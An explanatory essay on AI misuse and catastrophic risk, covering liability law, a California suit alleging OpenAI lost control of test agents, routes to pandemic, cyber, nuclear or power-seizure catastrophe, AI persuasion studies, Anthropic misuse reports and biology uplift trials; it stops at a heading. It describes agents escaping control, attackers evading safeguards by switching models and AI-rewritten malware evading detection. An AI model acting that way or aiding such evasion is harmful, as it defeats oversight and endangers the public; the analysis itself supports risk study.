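On 5 June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gun makers aided dealers' illegal sales. A company aids a crime only if it takes part in the crime and wants it to succeed. Knowing that some dealers break the law, and doing too little to stop them, is not enough.

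Here the maker's intention matters a great deal, which helps anyone who argues that AI is not meant to harm people. An AI company that knows some of its billion users are criminals does not become their accomplice merely by serving them. But Mexico needed to prove that the gun makers aided a crime only because the 2005 law blocked its simpler claims, such as negligence. No such law protects AI companies, so people who sue them can claim negligence without proving that anyone intended the harm.

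Technical differences also weaken the comparison with gun makers. A gun maker can't track how a pistol is used after selling it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers handles every request and can refuse requests or close accounts. The comparison fits open-weight models better, because anyone can download and run them without the developer knowing.

### California's suit against OpenAI

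On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's own warnings, made over nearly a decade, about AI-powered cyberattacks.

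California alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, and that the company broke the state's ban on unfair business practices, partly by misleading people about safety. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI wanted to hurt anyone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate cyberattacks.

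The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the state could count violations differently. The other demands could cost far more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

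OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with the attorney general.

This answer helps OpenAI on fairness but may hurt it on foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major lab has identified. Following common practice is also not a complete defence to negligence. In 1932 Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them. California still has to prove its allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The suit also concerns a loss of control, so a victory for the state would not settle what a company owes to the victims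 of a malicious user.

### Should the maker pay, or only the misuser?

One argument for punishing only the misuser is that the misuser alone chose to do harm. People don't generally blame a cutlery firm for a stabbing, and a firm that was liable for every crime committed with its knives might stop selling them. Holding AI companies responsible could have worse side effects. The companies might refuse legitimate questions from doctors and biologists, or read private conversations and report customers to the police. Small developers might be unable to afford the insurance, which would leave the market to large companies. Congress took a similar view of guns when it declared in the 2005 law that making an industry pay for harm caused solely by others abuses the legal system.

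Supporters of holding makers responsible argue more from prevention than from blame. A company can block a dangerous request for thousands of users at once, often more cheaply than the police can find the one user who intends harm. It also profits from the product and knows its weaknesses best. Punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, which weakens Andreessen's point that most misuse is already a crime.

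The prevention argument is strongest for the largest attacks, provided that courts require reasonable care rather than perfect safety. The two approaches are compatible, since a court can jail a poisoner and still make a careless company pay damages. New York's law allows for both. The text published by the New York State Senate keeps duties under other laws in place, but also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

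Even strict liability cannot fully deter the largest harms. No company could pay for a million deaths, and if civilisation collapsed there would be no court to order it to. A company that would be bankrupted by $100 billion in damages has no further financial reason to prevent $10 trillion in damages. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe the company risked. Judges and juries would then have to estimate how likely that catastrophe had been, and experts disagree widely about such estimates.

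## By what steps could misuse bring down a civilisation?

A pandemic is the most plausible way a small group could bring down a civilisation, because a contagious disease keeps spreading without further help from the attackers. Attacks on infrastructure, nuclear war and a permanent seizure of power would mostly require a government's resources or mistakes.

Any such attack has several stages, and failure at one of them is usually enough to stop it. If the stages are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

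P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

How much AI raises the chance of a successful attack depends greatly on whether it helps with one stage or with most of them. Suppose an attack has four stages with chances of success of 10%, 20%, 50% and 10%, which makes the overall chance one in 1,000. If AI advice raised the first figure from 10% to 90%, the attack would be nine times as likely to succeed, but it would still fail more than 99% of the time. If the advice instead tripled the chances at every stage except the 50% one, the attack would be 27 times as likely to succeed, with a chance of about one in 37.

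### Skill and motive

Mass killing takes both the wish to do it and the ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers can carry out a school shooting, but doesn't have the skill to release a plague. Amodei fears that AI could give him that skill by guiding him step by step through the work for weeks or months.

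He builds on a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about 25 years earlier. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, but expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put great destructive power within reach of individuals.

One difficulty for Amodei's argument is that terrorists are often well educated. In the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), the journalist Peter Bergen recalls a study he co-wrote of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and everyone who masterminded an attack had a degree. Amodei replies that we should expect this if only skilled people succeed. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a difficult attack and 10 of them have the skill. All the successful attackers will come from those 10, so a researcher who studies only successful attacks will miss the other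 990. The reply is sound, but it also means that nobody can learn from such studies how many unskilled people have the motive.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that people who could kill with a disease might not want to. A disease may infect the attacker, it's hard to aim at chosen enemies, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. Preparing it would also take more patience than most of them have. Bergen's history supports the objection. Someone who wants deaths and publicity can already get both with a rifle or a truck. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in a Florida nightclub in 2016. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, although the FBI concluded that their sender was Bruce Ivins, one of America's leading biological weapons researchers.

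Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Mass murderers tend to copy one another, so the popular method can change without any new technology, and the wish to kill as many people as possible and the ability to do it only have to coincide once. The objection is a good reason to expect few attempts, but it doesn't rule them out.

The need for accomplices is another obstacle that AI might weaken. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, examine whether terrorists could destroy humanity or cause a global collapse. They think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate everyone. But an individual would find it much harder than a group, and a group has to share one of the few beliefs that justify the killing. They mention cults that expect a better world to follow the destruction of this one, environmental extremists who regard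 humans as a disease, and, so far only in theory, people who would end all life to end all suffering. If AI agents could do the work of accomplices, a lone attacker would not need to convert anyone, and would have no associates who might go to the police.

### What happened when a cult tried

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, the money and the scientists. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it grew out of a yoga studio founded in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first said that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, but later decided that they should hasten it, apparently because the cult had spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CTC Sentinel.

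Aum tried biological weapons first. The head of the programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. In 1990 the cult drove trucks around Tokyo and sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace and an airport. In 1993 it sprayed what it hoped was anthrax. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even a member who had slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned. Bleek thinks the cult most probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even if it had, it would probably have failed to produce or spread the weapon.

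The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. (Amodei counts 14 dead, including a woman who died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability.) The main study of the cult's weapons, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), drew on interviews with imprisoned members. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria".

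This is tacit knowledge, skill that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Experts disagree about whether AI can replace it. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that AI instructions can contain critical errors that a novice would not recognise. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, as well as past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. They argue that language models can put into words what makes such work succeed. The bomb-maker's case is weaker evidence about work with living organisms, since Danzig also thinks that instructions help more in chemistry than in biology.

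An AI adviser could have explained why Aum's biological programme was failing, but the cult might not have listened. It tested its supposed toxin on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it anyway. After repeated failures, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

On the other hand, the cult had years to make mistakes. Neighbours complained about a foul smell when the cult sprayed its anthrax mixture from a roof. The police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. A more competent group with that much time, and an adviser to help it learn from each failure, might have got further.

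The Islamic State was far larger but also did badly. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, yet CTC Sentinel reports that it managed only crude chlorine bombs and low-concentration mustard gas. Both groups show that money and determination are not enough, but they made their attempts before capable AI models existed, so their failures don't show what the same people would have done with one.

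### An engineered pandemic

The attacker could be a cult, a lone scientist or a government. They would have to obtain or create a dangerous pathogen, produce it, release it so that it infects people, and have it spread faster than health authorities can respond.

AI could help attackers most in the early stages, by supplying knowledge and diagnosing failed experiments. Specialised design tools might also help them create new organisms. CTC Sentinel reports that Stanford scientists announced in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people. The few known attempts have most often failed because the attackers could not obtain a dangerous agent, as happened with Aum. Companies that make DNA to order could block some attackers at this step, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the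 1918 influenza.

Unlike other attacks, a pandemic can keep growing after the pathogen is released without further resources from the attacker. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, one case leads to about *R*^*n* new cases in the *n*th round of infection. With *R* = 3, the tenth round has about 59,000 cases. If isolation and vaccines bring *R* down to 0.9, the outbreak shrinks. Amodei thinks the attacker has the advantage because the disease spreads by itself, while governments have to organise tests, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people.

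He thinks casualties could reach the millions or more. That is plausible. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19, which nobody designed to kill, caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. It is harder to say how much worse an engineered disease could be. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that very lethal diseases generally spread less well, and that experts disagree about whether an attacker could engineer a disease that avoids this trade-off.

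Amodei also describes a more extreme possibility called mirror life, meaning organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Existing enzymes might be unable to break them down, so in the worst case they could crowd out other life. A 2024 scientific report concluded that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei says that only an AI model far more capable than those available when he wrote could help with this.

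### Attacks on power, finance and communications

The most likely attacker would be a government or hackers working for one. They would have to break into many systems, learn how the equipment at each site works, disrupt many sites at once, and keep them from recovering. AI agents could help at every stage except perhaps the last, because they can search thousands of systems for weaknesses at the same time.

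Past attackers have usually been unable to keep the systems down. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but engineers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. In April 2025 a technical failure, not an attack, blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and operators restored nearly all the power by the next morning.

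A simple model shows why repair matters so much. Suppose attackers disable *d* sites a day, and crews repair a fraction *r* of the broken sites each day. The number of broken sites settles at

*d* / *r*.

If attackers disable 10 sites a day and crews repair half of the broken ones each day, about 20 are out of service at any time. If crews can repair only one in 50 each day, the number rises to 500. AI could help attackers disable more sites by finding new ways in, but it could also help defenders find and fix the damage faster. Physical destruction would slow repairs sharply, because manufacturers often take more than a year to deliver the largest transformers.

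Finance and communications affect this calculation too. A bank with good backups can restore its records, but shops and delivery firms may stop working if customers can't pay for food or fuel in the meantime. Engineers need telephones and data links to coordinate repairs to other systems.

The largest plausible harm is probably an outage lasting weeks across a large region, with many deaths if water, heating and hospitals failed in winter. Collapse would require the damage to outlast stocks of food, fuel and spare parts in many countries at once. Amodei thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and he has some hope that defenders can keep up if they invest enough.

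### War and nuclear escalation

A government might start a war because AI had given it a military advantage, or terrorists might try to provoke a war between governments. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists could not plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so they would have to set off a state's arsenal. They might interfere with the computers that control weapons or warn of an attack, or carry out an attack themselves and plant evidence to frame a rival power.

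Either way, the attackers would have to create a false alarm or a real crisis, and leaders would have to believe it and order a launch before anyone corrected the mistake. The other side would also have to retaliate on a large scale. AI could help the attackers produce convincing forgeries and break into computers. Governments would make the attackers' work easier if they gave AI a role in launch decisions.

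The plan is most likely to fail where it depends on leaders and officers reacting as the attackers want. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. False beliefs do sometimes lead to war, though. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of defectors' false claims about weapons of mass destruction. CTC Sentinel estimates that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so American leaders had less reason to hesitate than they would have against Russia or China.

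Governments could also cause a nuclear war without terrorists. If AI could track missile submarines, for example, governments might escalate early. Amodei worries that powerful AI could also disable the satellites that detect launches, which might tempt a government to strike first. Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, describe several such routes in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, but they doubt that any will lead to war.

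Of the four routes, nuclear war is the one whose potential for enormous harm has been studied best, because the weapons already exist. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, most of them through famine after soot blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. That figure depends on uncertain assumptions about how much soot would rise from burning cities and how well survivors would adapt.

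### A permanent seizure of power

Amodei is probably more worried about people using AI to seize power than about loners using it to destroy. He has in mind those who already have a lot of power and lists them in order of concern: the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments with advanced AI, other undemocratic governments with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. He has a commercial interest in part of this argument, since he also recommends denying advanced chips to China and supplying AI to democracies' armed forces, and Anthropic has supplied it to them. But the danger he describes doesn't depend on how he ranks these groups.

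A would-be ruler would first need a large lead in AI. They would then have to replace the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation every government needs, overcome opponents at home and abroad, and stop anyone from catching up.

Attempts to seize power have often failed because people refused to cooperate. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could remove this obstacle. Autonomous drones could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and software that scanned everyone's messages could identify opponents before they organised. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

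Other countries, some with nuclear weapons, would still be obstacles. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a vastly superior AI. He also thinks a leading country could use its AI to build better AI and so increase its lead. Even if several powers remained equally strong, each might oppress its own people indefinitely. All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's. Amodei imagines it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

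A terrorist attack could also give a ruler an excuse to take complete control of a country. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite the Nazis, who did this in Germany after the Reichstag fire of 1933.

The worst outcome would be a worldwide tyranny that never ended, though its permanence is the hardest part of this scenario to justify. Dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused orders, but also because a ruler died or his allies turned on one another. Drones and surveillance would guard against disobedient soldiers much more reliably than against a ruler's death or infighting among his allies.

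### Can AI talk people into obedience?

A ruler who could persuade people would need less force, and AI is already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI model. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased donations by about 21p per person, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

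The AI models seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

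But most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

AI may also have few chances to persuade people this way outside an experiment. The participants had chosen to take part in online surveys, and their conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce without paying participants.

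Lack of interest in politics is another obstacle. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. It argues that most people will go on following little political news and that it will be hard to change many people's opinions for long.

Amodei predicts that future AI companions could know a person for years and essentially brainwash many people into any ideology. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 is evidence that a short conversation with a present chatbot would not do this, but it is a poor guide to years of contact. The participants could also hear other opinions, which a dictator might not allow. Even a shift of 1 or 2 points can decide a close election, which may be enough for someone to gain office legally before dismantling the limits on their power.

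### From mass death to collapse

A society can lose a large share of its people without collapsing. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but kingdoms, towns and the Church survived. Modern cities depend more on distant farms, power stations and specialists, so they may be more fragile, but they also have far better medicine, transport and knowledge to help them recover.

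The outcome probably depends most on whether survivors can restore essential services before supplies run out. A pandemic leaves the machines intact but removes the people who run them, including healthy workers who stay at home out of fear, whereas a cyberattack disables the machines and leaves the workers. The two at once would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because sick engineers repair less, which lowers *r* in the model above while the attack raises *d*. A large nuclear war would kill workers and destroy both equipment and harvests, which makes it the clearest route to collapse.

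Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two ways in which a smaller terrorist attack could endanger civilisation indirectly. Terrorists could sabotage a measure meant to prevent a disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Or they could provoke an overreaction, for example if a frightened government removed the safety limits from a very powerful AI system to hunt them down. Both would take much less skill than a direct attack but much more luck, since sabotaging the asteroid mission would matter only if an asteroid were coming. Writing in 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded that the likelihood of terrorism causing such harm was "extremely low" in the near to medium term, but they named AI as one of the advances that might lower the barriers considerably.

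### From collapse to extinction

Extinction is much harder to cause. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 8,000, a catastrophe would have to kill about 99.9999% of humanity, including people on remote islands and in isolated settlements.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, Vermeer and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they imagined AI itself as the attacker.

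Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reports that Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer explains that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

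Vermeer and colleagues could not rule out extinction by disease. Vermeer writes that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves, so the attacker would have to keep hunting for survivors after society had broken down.

The third scenario was deliberately heating the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, could make everywhere on Earth too hot to live in. The team considered this a true extinction threat, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it. Making that much gas would also require a large chemical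 industry, and other countries would have to fail to notice or stop it.

In all three scenarios, the team thought AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep going without human maintenance. Misuse is easier than the RAND scenarios in one respect, because a human attacker would supply the aim. The other three requirements would remain in some form, and the last might be harder for people than for machines, because the attackers would have to survive the catastrophe they caused.

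The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that once humans had permanently lost control, an AI system could take as long as it needed to kill the survivors. This is a serious objection if AI is the attacker, but it applies much less to a human group, whose members would grow old and would need food, fuel and transport in a world that had stopped producing them.

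Extinction might still follow later, even without another attack. The RAND team warned that a small surviving population, even one large enough to recover, would be far more vulnerable to a natural catastrophe such as a volcanic winter or a new disease.

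## How much does AI help attackers today?

AI already lets criminals and spies break into more computer systems with fewer people. The evidence that it helps anyone make a biological weapon is weaker. In the largest public laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held the novices back.

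### Espionage, extortion and fraud

Anthropic investigates suspicious accounts and publishes some of what it finds. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from seven areas that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026: cyber operations, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

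One espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Anthropic's findings fit public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The espionage group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

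The group used AI at every stage. When security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, attackers normally have to spend time and money replacing it. This group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. If other attackers can do the same, each detection will delay attackers less than it used to.

Anthropic also found several people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers. The same person collected login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Others took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records,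 and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom.

Most of the harm in these cases came from stolen data. At one energy company, though, the intruders claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

According to Anthropic, the attackers in the cyber operations exploited familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, but needed much less labour to do so. None of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. A single French-speaking activist attacked 42 political organisations, media outlets and related targets, and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates kept AI agents searching around the clock for unknown flaws in security products.

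People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so an attack does not have to be autonomous to be harmful.

AI can also produce a lot of material that has little effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. Fraudsters reached more people. One app studio in China ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps, which chatted over two weeks with at least 25,000 people who had been told the service was fully human.

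### Five biological cases

All five biological cases involved working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

The blocked request about the chikungunya virus came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The applicants presented the project as civilian but planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The platform's operator returned within days and later changed the software to send other companies' models the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

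In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these gave limited help, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design.

In the third case, someone used Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. That knowledge is useful both for weakening a virus and for strengthening one.

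The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes such as developing new painkillers. One told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins were involved. The instruction looks suspicious, but scientists have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as protecting unpublished results.

These cases are evidence that state-backed scientists want American AI models enough to evade the controls on them, but not that anyone is close to an attack, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

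### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's staff have also looked for trends. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined three things:

score = threat posed by the user + model's contribution + actual or potential damage.

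Adding the factors, rather than multiplying them as security specialists often do, keeps someone on the list who has built working malware but not yet attacked anybody. That person has done no damage, so multiplying would make their whole score zero. The disadvantage of adding is that the score doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help preparing for an attack. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The second group scored about 10 points higher on average.

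Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so the people who got the most dangerous kinds of help were often not the most expert.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so 56% is not the share of all malicious users who pose a serious risk.

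### What these records leave out

None of these records includes a comparison group. ShinyHunters robbed companies before it had capable AI, and nobody knows how many of its recent victims would have escaped if it hadn't used AI. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI helped from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has to guess what the same people would have done without AI.

The company also chose which cases to publish, and says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel examples. This makes them poor evidence of how often a kind of misuse happens, though they are good evidence that it is possible. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in customers believing that its models are powerful and well guarded.

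Other gaps in the evidence make the problem look smaller than it is. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, so its reports probably leave out careful attackers. It cannot see what people do with other companies' models or with models on their own computers. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in its September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Its safeguards may have kept attackers from using them, or it may have failed to detect those who did.

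### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that compared novices with and without access to AI models. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. The first group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 people could use only the internet.

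The participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to work out which materials to ask for.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

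(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79,

which taken alone would mean that AI made success slightly less likely. But it rests on nine successful people. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it.

The individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group managed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

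Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The paper concludes that AI probably did not have a large effect, and that a bigger trial would be needed to measure a small one.

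The result surprised most of the specialists and skilled forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk, according to a post by a member of the trial's team (METR, 2026). Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

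### The computer-based study

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background worked on the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks either with AI or with the internet alone.

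With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had tried four of the eight sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those four. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The multiplier also makes the novices sound more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique in an individual's newsletter, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. A person who gets five in six answers wrong is still far from able to run a dangerous project.

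| Result | With AI | Internet only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Hong and colleagues |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Hong and colleagues |
| Accuracy on computer-based biology problems | About 17% | About 5% | *Novice Uplift?* |

The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them. Some participants must have asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers. If so, people could get more help from the same models by becoming better at using them.

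### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while the main measure in the laboratory trial required success at three hard tasks in a row, so failing one meant getting no credit for the tasks already completed. The age of the models does not explain the difference, since both studies used models from around mid-2025.

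Many people thought the novices' lack of tacit knowledge explained the rest. It probably explains some of it, but researchers at SecureBio and RAND found another part of the explanation when they went through the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) focuses on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable approach at the computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as if 44 people had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

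In fact many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had a workable approach in their last attempt. The success rate among people who could have succeeded was therefore

12/29 ≈ 41%, and not 12/56 ≈ 21%.

If all 60 people had started with a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, much of the failure came from bad advice.

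Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not make. The older models were also worse at answering badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. Repeating the trial with current models could therefore show a larger effect, even if laboratory skill is still just as hard to acquire.

Trials like this can understate or overstate the risk. METR notes that many participants were slow to learn how to use AI, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. A determined attacker might also take years instead of eight weeks. But Active Site gave its participants a stocked laboratory and models without safety filters. An attacker would have to obtain both and keep the work secret.

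### Should we worry more about novices or experts?

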